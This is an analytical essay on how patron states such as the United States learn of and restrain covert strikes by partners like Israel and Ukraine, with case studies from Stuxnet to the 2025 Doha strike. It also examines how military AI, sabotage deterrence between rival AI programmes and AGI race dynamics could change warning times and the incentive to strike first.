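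Estimates of the damage the worm did vary. Obama's officials estimated that it set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but outside experts were more sceptical. Sanger's sources said that an attack in the summer of 2010 disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running. A December 2010 analysis, reprinted in D'Ascanio's (2015) case study, also called *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Either the plant suffered two such losses or one of the dates is wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the insiders' other recollections.

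Those memories include an accusation that Israel caused the worm to escape from Natanz and spread around the world in the summer of 2010. One of the officials who briefed Obama said, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis," and added that they did not know whether Americans had been part of it. Vice-President Biden blamed Israel outright. Sanger says it is unclear who introduced the error in the code.

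A 2016 documentary, *Zero Days*, went further, citing anonymous American sources who said that Israel had released a more aggressive version on its own. According to Dark Reading's account of the film, *Stuxnet Part Of Widespread Cyber-Intrusion Of Iranian Infrastructure, New Film Claims*, each country could act alone as long as it kept the other informed. Liam O'Murchu, who studied the worm at the security company Symantec, confirmed that later versions spread much more aggressively, but code cannot show which government wanted that. Ralph Langner, another specialist, saw no evidence in the code that the spreading was an accident. The Forward's *Cyber Warfare Is Real* criticizes the film for including no Israeli account, and American officials had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for the escape.

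The White House's uncertainty may be more revealing than the accusation, because the United States had helped write this weapon and was running the programme jointly with its partner, yet the president's briefers could not tell him who had changed it. Obama ordered the attacks to continue, and within a week another version was at work in Natanz.

### Two hours' notice at Natanz

On 11 April 2021 an explosion destroyed the power supply at Natanz. The United States and Iran had begun indirect talks in Vienna that week on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement. Israel never claimed responsibility, but American and Israeli officials told the New York Times that Mossad had given Washington less than two hours' warning. Biden's officials said this broke an unwritten agreement to tell Washington about covert operations early enough for it to object, according to The Times of Israel's *Officials say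 US dependent on Israel's intel on Iran*.

The CIA's director, William Burns, telephoned Yossi Cohen, then head of Mossad, to complain. Cohen blamed operational constraints and uncertainty about the exact timing. About two weeks later he met Biden and Burns in Washington and received what sources called a warm welcome, according to a newspaper account republished by Middle East Transparent. In remarks quoted in Antiwar.com's *Sullivan*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called certain activities "unhelpful to diplomacy" and said the two countries should have a policy of "no surprises". Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade.

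In 2021 Israel kept to the letter of its agreement with the United States but left the Americans no time to use it. Washington had about as little time in October 1973, but Meir had promised not to attack.

### Pagers and a "special capability"

On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. The operation had begun about ten years earlier, when Hezbollah unknowingly started buying walkie-talkies from Israel, a retired Israeli agent told CBS in an interview reported by Fortune (2024). The preparations involved no troop movements that a satellite could have detected.

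Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, called the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, several minutes before the pagers exploded. He said an operation in Lebanon was coming but refused to give details, according to a US official cited in Axios' *Israel didn't tell U.S. in advance about Hezbollah pager attack, officials said* (2024). Daniel Shapiro, the former ambassador to Israel, was working at the Pentagon at the time. He told The Jerusalem Post that Gallant had mentioned a "special capability", and that the Americans learned what it was from CNN. The Americans got no warning of the second day's explosions, according to AP's *Israel warned US of operation in Lebanon, but gave no details* (2024).

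Gallant recalls in Jewish Insider's *Gallant* (2025) that ten days later he gave Austin 15 minutes' notice that Israel was about to kill Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Israel used an ordinary air strike, so an ally does not need exotic technology to leave its patron with little warning. The Jerusalem Post's *US Defense Sec. Austin furious with Gallant over lack-of-notice on Nasrallah strike* reports that Austin was furious and that the United States had repeatedly asked Israel to avoid a wider war. In October the United States nevertheless sent Israel a missile-defence battery with about 100 American soldiers to operate it.

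### Drones inside Russia

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries hidden inside Russia and hit bombers at several air bases. It had planned the attack, Operation Spiderweb, for a year and a half. Kyiv claimed to have disabled 34 per cent of Russia's strategic bomber fleet, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump reportedly wasn't informed about Ukraine's planned drone strike on Russian bombers*. Kyiv also said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials soon estimated about 20, with roughly half of those destroyed. Russia had been using these bombers to fire missiles at Ukraine, so the attack did not start a war. But the bombers are also part of Russia's nuclear forces, which makes an attack on them especially alarming to a patron.

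Ukraine's security service said that its operators flew the drones remotely and that AI software took over when some lost their signal. The software may have helped more drones reach their targets, but Washington was surprised because of concealment methods that a secret service might have used 50 years ago. Ukraine hid the operation with wooden cabins and lorries, and told few people about it.

The White House said in a statement that Trump had no advance notice of Spiderweb (Meduza, *White House says President Trump had no advance knowledge*, 2025), and a Ukrainian security official said the same. Preparations were already under way in February 2025, when Trump told Zelenskyy in the Oval Office that he did not "have the cards" and briefly suspended intelligence sharing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The suspension could hurt Ukrainian troops at the front, but it did not stop the preparations.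 It also gave Zelenskyy good reason not to confide in Trump.

Operation Spiderweb both impressed and angered Trump, and his officials argued again about whether to abandon Ukraine, according to reporting from The Atlantic summarised in Meduza's *Kyiv's 'Spiderweb' drone strike prompts White House debate* (2025). On 17 June Zelenskyy said that the United States was considering buying Ukrainian drones, according to Global Voices' *How the impact of 'Operation Spiderweb' is reshaping Russia's war on Ukraine* (2025), so a patron embarrassed by its partner's successful new weapon may still want to buy it.

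### What did Trump know about Doha?

On 9 September 2025 Israel fired missiles at a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, the capital of Qatar, which hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East. The leaders had gathered to discuss President Trump's proposal for ending the war in Gaza. The strike killed five Hamas members and a Qatari officer, but Hamas said its top leaders survived.

Before Israel's strike on Hamas in Qatar, the US military saw Israeli jets flying east but did not know what was happening. It asked Israel for an explanation, which arrived when missiles were already in the air, according to three American officials cited in Axios' *Israel's attack in Qatar infuriated Trump advisers, officials say* (2025). Israel's notice gave no location, an official told Flaherty (2025) in *Israel told US military of plan to strike Hamas*. Qatar's prime minister said the American warning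 reached his country ten minutes after the first explosion, according to All Israel News' *As details of Qatar operation leak, Israeli officials worry*.

Three Israeli officials gave a different account in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), saying that Netanyahu called Trump at about 8 am Washington time, some 50 minutes before the first reports of explosions. "Trump didn't say no," one said. Trump denied knowing beforehand, and Netanyahu's office publicly confirmed his version. But another official said that Israel had decided to support the White House's denials for the sake of the relationship, so the office would have confirmed Trump's version whether or not it was true.

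A White House source described to The Times of Israel a suspicion in Washington that Netanyahu was deliberately vague to avoid a veto. This could reconcile the accounts. If Netanyahu told Trump that he was about to hit Hamas and did not mention Qatar, both men could believe they were telling the truth. Seven Israeli officials insisted that the White House knew earlier than it admitted, but none described the call in detail.

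The strike on Doha also led to the most visible penalty. Three weeks later, with Trump beside him, Netanyahu phoned Qatar's prime minister from the White House to apologise. Trump then promised to defend Qatar against future attacks.

| Operation | What Washington knew beforehand | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, April 2021 | Under two hours' notice | Complained, then received Mossad's chief warmly |
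| Pagers, September 2024 | Minutes' notice and no details | Sent more help to defend Israel |
| Spiderweb, June 2025 | Nothing, by all accounts | Debated abandoning Ukraine, then discussed buying its drones |
| Doha, September 2025 | Minutes' notice, or about 50 minutes according to Israelis | Got Israel to apologise and gave Qatar a guarantee |

### Punishment after the fact

None of these operations stayed secret for long, and suspicion fell on the right country almost at once. The partner had hidden the preparations but not its role, so the patron could still punish it. The partner therefore had little reason to discount the penalty in the hope of escaping notice, as in the earlier example of sabotage.

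A patron that is unlikely to discover a strike in advance has to threaten a much larger penalty to deter it. Suppose a strike is worth 20 to a partner and the patron would impose a penalty of 5 afterwards, leaving the partner a net gain of 15. If the patron finds out in advance, it blocks the strike and the partner loses 5 in wasted effort and embarrassment. If the patron would discover an air raid 90 per cent of the time, the partner's expected gain is 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 5, or −3, so it does not try. If the patron would discover a hidden operation only 20 per cent of the time, the expected gain is 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 5, or 11. To make the hidden operation unattractive, the patron would have to raise the later penalty from 5 to about 19.

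Washington has come nowhere near doing this. Punishment cannot undo an attack, and the patron usually still needs the partner afterward. In 2021, Biden wanted Israeli intelligence on Iran as much after the explosion at Natanz as before it. The patron has also lost its chance to bargain. In October 2024, American officials could discuss with Israel which Iranian sites to spare, but before the Natanz explosion they had less than two hours, which was too little time for such a discussion.

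A patron can partly make up for not seeing the preparations by stating its objection long before any particular plan exists. Kissinger's standing advice to Meir against striking first worked in 1973 because she expected to need American arms. In 2021 Israel knew just as well that it was supposed to notify Washington of covert operations, but nothing it urgently needed depended on doing so.

The patron can also warn the target. In the spring of 2026, while the United States was negotiating with Iran, American officials feared that Israel would kill the two chief Iranian negotiators, Abbas Araghchi and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf. They had learned that at least Ghalibaf was on an Israeli target list and had asked Israel to refrain. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. officials believed Israel was plotting to kill Iranian negotiators* (2026), they also asked other countries in the region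 to alert Iran. Pakistani fighters escorted the Iranian delegation to talks in Islamabad, and on the way home its plane made an emergency landing after Iranian security reported an Israeli threat. Both men survived to negotiate again in June. It is unknown whether Israel meant to kill them during the talks. But a secret attack depends on the target not expecting it, so a patron that only suspects one may still be able to spoil it with a warning. This is risky because it helps an enemy against a partner, and a partner that finds out will hide its next plan more carefully.

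### Ignorance by choice

All this assumes that the patron wants to know. It may prefer not to, because a patron that learns of a plan has to forbid it or share the blame. According to the Kremlin, Trump told Vladimir Putin after Spiderweb that the Americans had received no advance notice. This was useful to say after an attack on Russia's nuclear bombers, and Trump could not have said it truthfully if Zelenskyy had consulted him. If the Israeli officials are right, Trump did know about the Doha strike in advance and preferred to look as though he had not.

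Patrons do not always prefer ignorance, though. The Americans pressed Israel for advance warning in 2012 because Iran might have retaliated against their own forces. Austin's anger over the Nasrallah strike seems to have been real, and he had American troops in the region to protect. A patron probably values deniability most when the enemy will believe the denial, and Iran was unlikely to believe an American denial of involvement in an Israeli air raid that used American-made aircraft.

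Washington deliberately left Israel some room for covert operations against Iran. The 2015 nuclear agreement included a promise by the major powers to help Iran protect its nuclear sites from sabotage, but State Department officials said the promise would not protect the sites from Israel. In 2012 the Obama administration had refused to sell Israel the aircraft and bombs it wanted for a raid on Fordow, while encouraging it to do more in secret. This reduced the danger of open war that year, but it also steered Israel towards the kind of attack Washington was least able to supervise. In 2021 Mossad carried out such an attack with less than two hours' notice.

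## Does military AI make striking first more tempting, and what warning would remain?

The attacks that surprised Washington between 2021 and 2025 depended little on AI. Israel and Ukraine relied on concealment, and AI software only helped some of Ukraine's drones finish their flights. But a state could use AI in ways that are even harder to spot than a lorry full of drones, and some of these uses could also change how much it gains by striking first.

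"Pre-emptive use of military AI" can mean four things. A state might use AI to find targets and assign weapons for an ordinary air or missile strike. It might let AI carry out a cyber-attack. It might hand decisions to autonomous weapons before any fighting starts, because it fears human commanders would react too slowly. Or it might attack a rival's AI programme, with any kind of weapon, before the programme produces something decisive.

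Not all of these are strictly pre-emptive. An attack on an AI programme is almost always preventive. Handing decisions to machines is not an attack, although it could start a war if a machine misidentifies something harmless as an enemy launch.

### What an outsider could see

| Use of AI | Visible from outside | Hidden | Last chance to call it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air or missile strike planned with AI | Aircraft, munitions, practice flights | The target list; drones already in place | Until crews release their weapons |
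| Cyber-attack run by AI | Very little | Access already gained to a network | Perhaps seconds before it starts |
| Autonomous weapons with early authority to fire | The weapons, exercises, published rules | A software update that changes when they may fire | Before the update takes effect |
| Attack on a rival's AI programme | The rival's data centres, chip purchases and power use; the attacker's aircraft, if it uses any | Sabotage; how good the rival's latest model is | Hours for an air raid, perhaps none for sabotage |

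The data centres behind the most advanced AI are easier to find than their use is to identify. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that they are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is answering customers' questions or planning an air campaign.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both believe they are ahead. In the earlier bargaining example, two evenly matched states would each lose a tenth of a territory's value by fighting over it, so both preferred a wide range of deals to war. If each privately thinks its AI gives it a 60 per cent chance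 of winning, each expects 50 per cent of the value from a war after that loss, and only an even split will satisfy both. This happens even if neither gains by striking first.

### How much warning AI would remove

In 1967 armies gathered in plain sight for three weeks, and Johnson had at least three days' warning that Israel was close to attacking. On 6 October 1973 Meir promised not to strike first less than two hours before Israeli aircraft could have done so. On 24 June 2025 Israeli aircraft were already flying when Trump phoned Netanyahu, who still called off strikes on many of the targets.

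Each time, people had to move heavy equipment, and a commander could still send them new orders. AI speeds up planning an attack much more than moving the equipment. In a hypothetical raid, staff officers need ten days to choose targets and routes, ground crews need three days to prepare the aircraft, and the flight takes two hours. If AI cuts the planning to one day, a patron that hears of the raid when planning begins has about four days to stop it instead of 13. A patron that first learns of it from satellite pictures of bombs being moved has as much time as before. The lost days still matter because a patron could use them to offer something in return, as Panetta did in 2012 when he showed Barak what an American bomb could do to Fordow.

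A cyber-attack has no flight time in which to detect it, and an intruder can enter a network months ahead and wait. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could go into a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. The intruder's patron might not know about the intrusion either. When Stuxnet's code was changed, the president's briefers could not tell him who had done it, even though Americans had helped to write it.

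A government may authorise an autonomous weapon to fire without human approval long before any crisis. After that, there may be no human choice left for a patron to influence. The patron therefore has to object when its partner changes the rules, even though nobody is expecting a war at that point.

### Would AI make a first strike more likely to work?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) describes how military AI might make striking first more tempting by making nuclear missiles easier to find. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. Many states protect that ability by hiding missiles on lorries or submarines. Horowitz describes how drones could watch the lorries continuously while algorithms combine the drones' pictures with other intelligence,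 almost in real time. Seabed sensors could listen for submarines in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A government that thought its missiles had become easy to find might fire them in a crisis for fear of losing them.

But Horowitz doubts that this would work soon. The attacker has to track every launcher at once, pass the positions to its own forces and hit the launchers before they drive away, while the rival tries to hide them. Suppose the rival has 20 launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is only 36 per cent. At 99 per cent for each launcher, it is 82 per cent, which leaves nearly one chance in five that the rival can retaliate.

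If the missiles are nuclear, a single survivor could destroy a city, so even very good AI may not make the attack attractive. But a state attacking conventional missiles does not need to hit them all. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, it can expect to destroy 19 of the 20, which most air forces would consider a great success. AI is therefore likely to make conventional first strikes tempting well before nuclear ones, and most partners would be considering conventional strikes. South Korea is in the worst position, because its Kill Chain plan would use conventional missiles against nuclear ones.

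There is little sign that better AI tempted anyone into the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026. Trump, Netanyahu and their officials cited uranium enrichment, missiles and failed talks as their reasons. This is weak evidence, though, because software that found targets faster could have made the generals' plans look more promising without any politician mentioning it.

### Giving machines authority too early

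Militaries want AI partly because it lets them act faster than an opponent. Horowitz warns that a government expecting to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that it will have no time to decide about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report an attack) or pre-delegation (authorising local commanders to fire without further orders).

Horowitz expects that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the less reason it will have to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed. American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in the core of their nuclear forces, and France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep it out of key nuclear decisions. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, whose arsenals are more vulnerable, might find automation more tempting. Horowitz presents this as a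 prediction, since militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems and there is very little evidence either way.

The worry about unreliable systems is better founded. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an incoming American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. A future officer in his position might trust the machine more. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which Horowitz cites, people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A system for detecting nuclear attacks would have a further weakness, because its designers would have to train it mostly on simulations.

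Horowitz expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little, often after accidents, and to judge it about right only with experience. If so, the most dangerous time is soon after a military adopts a system, which in a race may also be when its rival is most nervous.

Faster detection could also make a crisis safer. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and analysts need four minutes to confirm the launch, the leader has six minutes to decide. AI that confirms it in one minute would give the leader nine, and a better chance of recognising a false alarm. But a military can also use the faster confirmation to shoot three minutes sooner. South Korea originally allowed about three minutes for the decision in a Kill Chain strike. An ally with officers in the same headquarters might reasonably ask that any time the software saves go to that decision.

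### Attacking a rival's AI programme

Most writing on AI and preventive war concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses them. Either may give one state a decisive lead, because the first state to build it might use it to build still better AI, and rivals might never catch up.

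Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, asked whether this prospect could lead to war. They examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The later published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, kept that conclusion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which the risk depends:

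- how the balance of power is likely to shift
- how well the various ways of attacking would work
- what they would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The same variables fit Israel's decisions to bomb Iraq's nuclear programme in 1981 but not Iran's in 2012. Israel feared Iran's programme at least as much, but bombing it would have achieved less.

An AI programme is in some ways a harder target than a reactor. Iraq could not move Osirak overnight, but a company can copy a finished model to another site in hours. An attacker might still delay the programme by destroying the data centres needed to train the next model, much as Israel hoped to delay Iran's nuclear programme.

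The RAND researchers found that leaders would feel the most pressure to attack if they expected AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage that would come quickly and last. Leaders' beliefs about AGI could therefore matter as much as its actual capabilities. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, saw a similar pattern in RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures, including the meetings where someone might ask what allies will do.

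Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI would be attacking from a position of strength, while one that is behind would be provoking a rival that may soon be far stronger. If the United States gained such a monopoly, it might be the government most tempted to strike, and its allies and clients would have to restrain it.

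### Sabotage as a way of keeping the peace

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that states will threaten each other's AI programmes and hope to use the threat as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI, and because every state knows this, none should try. The sabotage could start with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

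The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts before its rival has attacked anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat therefore works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

That comparison only partly supports their case. Decades of sabotage and threats slowed Iran, but it responded to the 2021 explosion at Natanz by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, and the dispute later led to two wars within a year. The United States and China could not fight such wars without risking a nuclear exchange.

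Critics have disputed nearly every step of the proposal. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so is not credible. Neither side could tell when the dangerous moment had come, and each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could also stop them from striking. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear line because everybody can recognise a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence.

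Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could draw a line at the point where AI systems take over AI research completely and begin designing their own successors. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, long enough to act. They add that vague threats can also deter. The United States has never defined exactly which cyber-attacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no enemy has shut down its power grid. They also think many of the critics' complaints are about the race itself, which would make rivals suspicious even without the scheme.

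In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney puts numbers on the dispute, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and another 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. That result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates, rising to 39 per cent if each is ten points higher and falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower.

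The two approaches lead to opposite advice about data centres. The RAND researchers want governments to disperse and harden them so that an attack achieves less. Delaney notes that anyone who wants mutual sabotage to work should build them in remote places and avoid making them too secure, so that rivals can watch them and, if necessary, break them without killing many people. Hardening is the more natural choice for a government that feels threatened, but dispersal also makes a programme harder for an ally or a worried neighbour to monitor.

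### When a worse disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large danger might not make rivals in a race for AGI more careful. Tan models the decision of when to switch on an AGI that might prove uncontrollable, so "preemption" here means switching it on before the rival does, not launching a military first strike.

Two equal rivals each want an AGI worth V. The one that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader gets the rest. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The two can expect

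leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. When a government compares leading with following, it cancels out, and leading is better as soon as V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

which does not contain D. Deploying is worth more than having no AGI at all only when V is above

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region", where a rational government deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

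Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets nothing. The region where each side would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed, then covers AGI values from 20 to 120. If the AGI is worth 60, for example, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50. If each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the upper limit rises to 1,020 but the lower limit stays at 20, so the greater danger doesn't make either side wait.

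In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back survives, so the possible damage from a war still counts against attacking. With the same numbers, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120, or 1,020 if the war would be ten times as destructive.

The result depends on each government being sure that its rival will deploy if it does not. Suppose a government puts the chance of this at r and expects to lose nothing if both hold back. In the example with an AGI worth 60, its expected loss is 50r from waiting and 30 from leading, so it should wait if r is below 60 per cent. With the larger catastrophe, the losses are 500r and 480, so it should wait if r is below 96 per cent. When a government is unsure what its rival will do, a greater danger does make waiting more attractive.

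Another RAND study, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more hopeful. By Tan's account, it finds that mutual restraint can last if the risk from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that this describes governments that have not yet begun to race. The disagreement is over whether the United States and China can still influence each other's choices, and neither model can settle that.

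Tan also shows that sharing the gains would help. In the first example, the suicide region disappears if the follower is assured of about 45 per cent of the AGI's value. Few governments would offer a rival that much, but a patron might offer a partner a large share of its own AI's capabilities.

### Reasons to wait

Rendall and colleagues take the dangers of a race very seriously, but they give several reasons to doubt that it would lead to preventive war. Many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyber-attacks might not stop a rival's programme, and a missile strike would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looks like ordinary business. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

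Disbelief may stop providing protection. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI, and quote Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader who believes that has the expectations that the RAND researchers considered most dangerous.

How gradually the technology spreads may matter more. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single day when a state gained total dominance or had to attack. Clark similarly concludes from the RAND work that a government with time to catch up has less reason to fight. Some writers also expect espionage to keep any lead short. A partner that can wait for its patron to share a new capability, or to steal the enemy's, is under less pressure to strike soon.

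RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains conflicting views on whether the worst danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself, and on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance at all.

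### A partner's calculation

Nearly all of this work is about two great powers, usually the United States and China, that have nuclear weapons, large AI industries and a great deal to lose. Russia is the closest these debates come to considering a weaker state. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Delaney agrees that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. But Russia has its own nuclear arsenal and no patron to restrain it.

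A partner such as Israel, South Korea or Taiwan is more likely to worry about a neighbour's missiles, drones and air defences than about superintelligence. Each improvement in the neighbour's software could make the partner's own weapons less useful, just as Iran's underground plant at Fordow made Israel's bombs less useful in 2012. Satellites cannot photograph a software update as they photographed Fordow, so the partner may have to guess when it will lose its chance to strike. A frightened government is likely to guess too early a date.

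The partner also weighs a great-power war differently from the patron. It could suffer terribly in one, but it may expect to suffer terribly at its neighbour's hands anyway. Suppose a partner's strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a great-power war that would do 1,000 units of harm to the patron and 200 to the partner. The expected harm from that risk is 100 to the patron but only 20 to the partner. If the partner expects 50 units of harm from waiting, because the enemy's new drones will soon overwhelm its defences, it gains 30 by striking, and the patron needs a penalty of at least 30 to stop it.

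If the partner instead thinks the great-power war is equally likely whether or not it strikes, the 20 cancels out, as the catastrophe does in Tan's model, and the necessary penalty rises to 50. Warning this partner that a strike could start a world war will have no effect, however bad the war would be. The patron would do better to persuade it that the war is avoidable, or to supply defences that make waiting less dangerous.

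Horowitz's argument about second strikes covers only nuclear states, but it may also apply to partners without nuclear weapons, which rely on a patron to retaliate for them. If such a partner begins to doubt its patron, it may feel as exposed as a state with a vulnerable arsenal and be as tempted to let machines fire first. Threatening to abandon a partner, which worked on Meir in 1973, could then push it towards the automation that the patron most wants to prevent.

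Punishment would also be harder, because a patron has to know which partner to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja can argue that sabotage, by contrast, deters even when nobody knows who did it, because the damage itself is the deterrent. Suspicion fell on Israel almost at once after the pagers exploded, but a partner might hope that an AI-run cyber-attack would look like the work of criminals or another state, and so take the threat of punishment less seriously.

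## Could patrons control how partners use military AI?

A partner that expects to escape blame for an AI-run cyber-attack has little reason to fear punishment. Its patron might do better to control what the attack requires. The United States similarly rationed South Korea's fuel in the 1950s and withheld radio codes from Israel in 1991. A patron could also agree on rules with its partner before any crisis, as the United States did with Taiwan in 1954.

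### What partners depend on

Few American partners could build an advanced military AI system alone. Companies train a large model on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months, and American firms design most of those chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. The supplier can refuse further requests if a military uses the model on the supplier's computers, usually through a rented cloud service, but can do very little to control its use if the military keeps a copy on its own machines.

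The system also needs information. Satellites relay video from drones and carry orders back to them. A patron's intelligence agencies may supply the images and intercepted signals that software or analysts search for targets.

How quickly a cutoff affects the partner depends on the supply. Losing a satellite link disrupts a remotely piloted drone within seconds. A list of mobile missile launchers' locations goes out of date in hours or days, while a shortage of chips may not matter until the partner wants to train its next model. To stop an imminent strike, a patron has to withhold something the partner needs to carry out that strike.

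Dependence can also be mutual. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, so a quarrel that interrupted production would hurt the American AI industry too.

### American missiles in Ukrainian hands

Washington has limited Ukraine's strikes on Russia since 2022, although Russia started the war. When it sent Ukraine HIMARS rocket launchers that year, it secretly altered them so that they could not fire the longer-range ATACMS missile, the Wall Street Journal reported. It supplied some ATACMS in 2023 but did not let Ukraine fire them into Russia until November 2024. In August 2025 the Journal reported that the Pentagon had introduced a review that spring, giving the defence secretary the final say on such attacks, and had rejected at least one. Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia again that November.

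No other control described here is as direct. The American government could refuse before each launch, and a refusal stopped that missile.

Information is harder to control once a partner has it. A 2025 New York Times account by Adam Entous describes American officers at a base in Wiesbaden, Germany, giving Ukrainians the locations of Russian targets, called "points of interest". The officers used Maven, a Pentagon system in which AI picks out possible targets in satellite pictures and other data. In April 2022, according to Entous, American naval officers mentioned on a routine call with the Ukrainians that they could see the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The Ukrainians then sank it with their own missiles, which the Americans had not known could reach it.

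In March 2025, after quarrelling with Zelenskyy in the Oval Office, Trump suspended arms deliveries to Ukraine and then, by 5 March, intelligence sharing. The satellite company Maxar cut off the images Ukraine had been getting through a US government programme. Ukrainian troops lost this help just as Russia was driving them out of its Kursk region. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed intelligence sharing the same day.

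The pause therefore won a diplomatic concession in less than a week, but it did not stop Ukraine from attacking. In the early hours of 11 March, before the pause ended, Ukraine used drones it had made itself to launch its largest attack on the Moscow region up to then, sending more than 300 into Russia by Moscow's count.

### When a company holds the switch

SpaceX's Starlink network gives Ukrainian forces satellite internet, which they have used to steer drones. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea so that explosive drone boats could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Elon Musk, who runs the company, refused. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", and later that American sanctions barred it from serving Crimea without government approval. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned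 the coverage off, but later acknowledged that it had never been on. The attack failed, but the next month Ukrainian drone boats entered the harbour.

Musk restrained Ukraine much as a patron might, because he feared escalation, and there is no sign that any American official told him to. The Pentagon took on a Starlink contract for Ukraine in 2023, which gave the government more influence over the service. SpaceX can also tell its users apart. In February 2026 it began to serve only registered terminals in Ukraine, which cut off Russian units using smuggled terminals.

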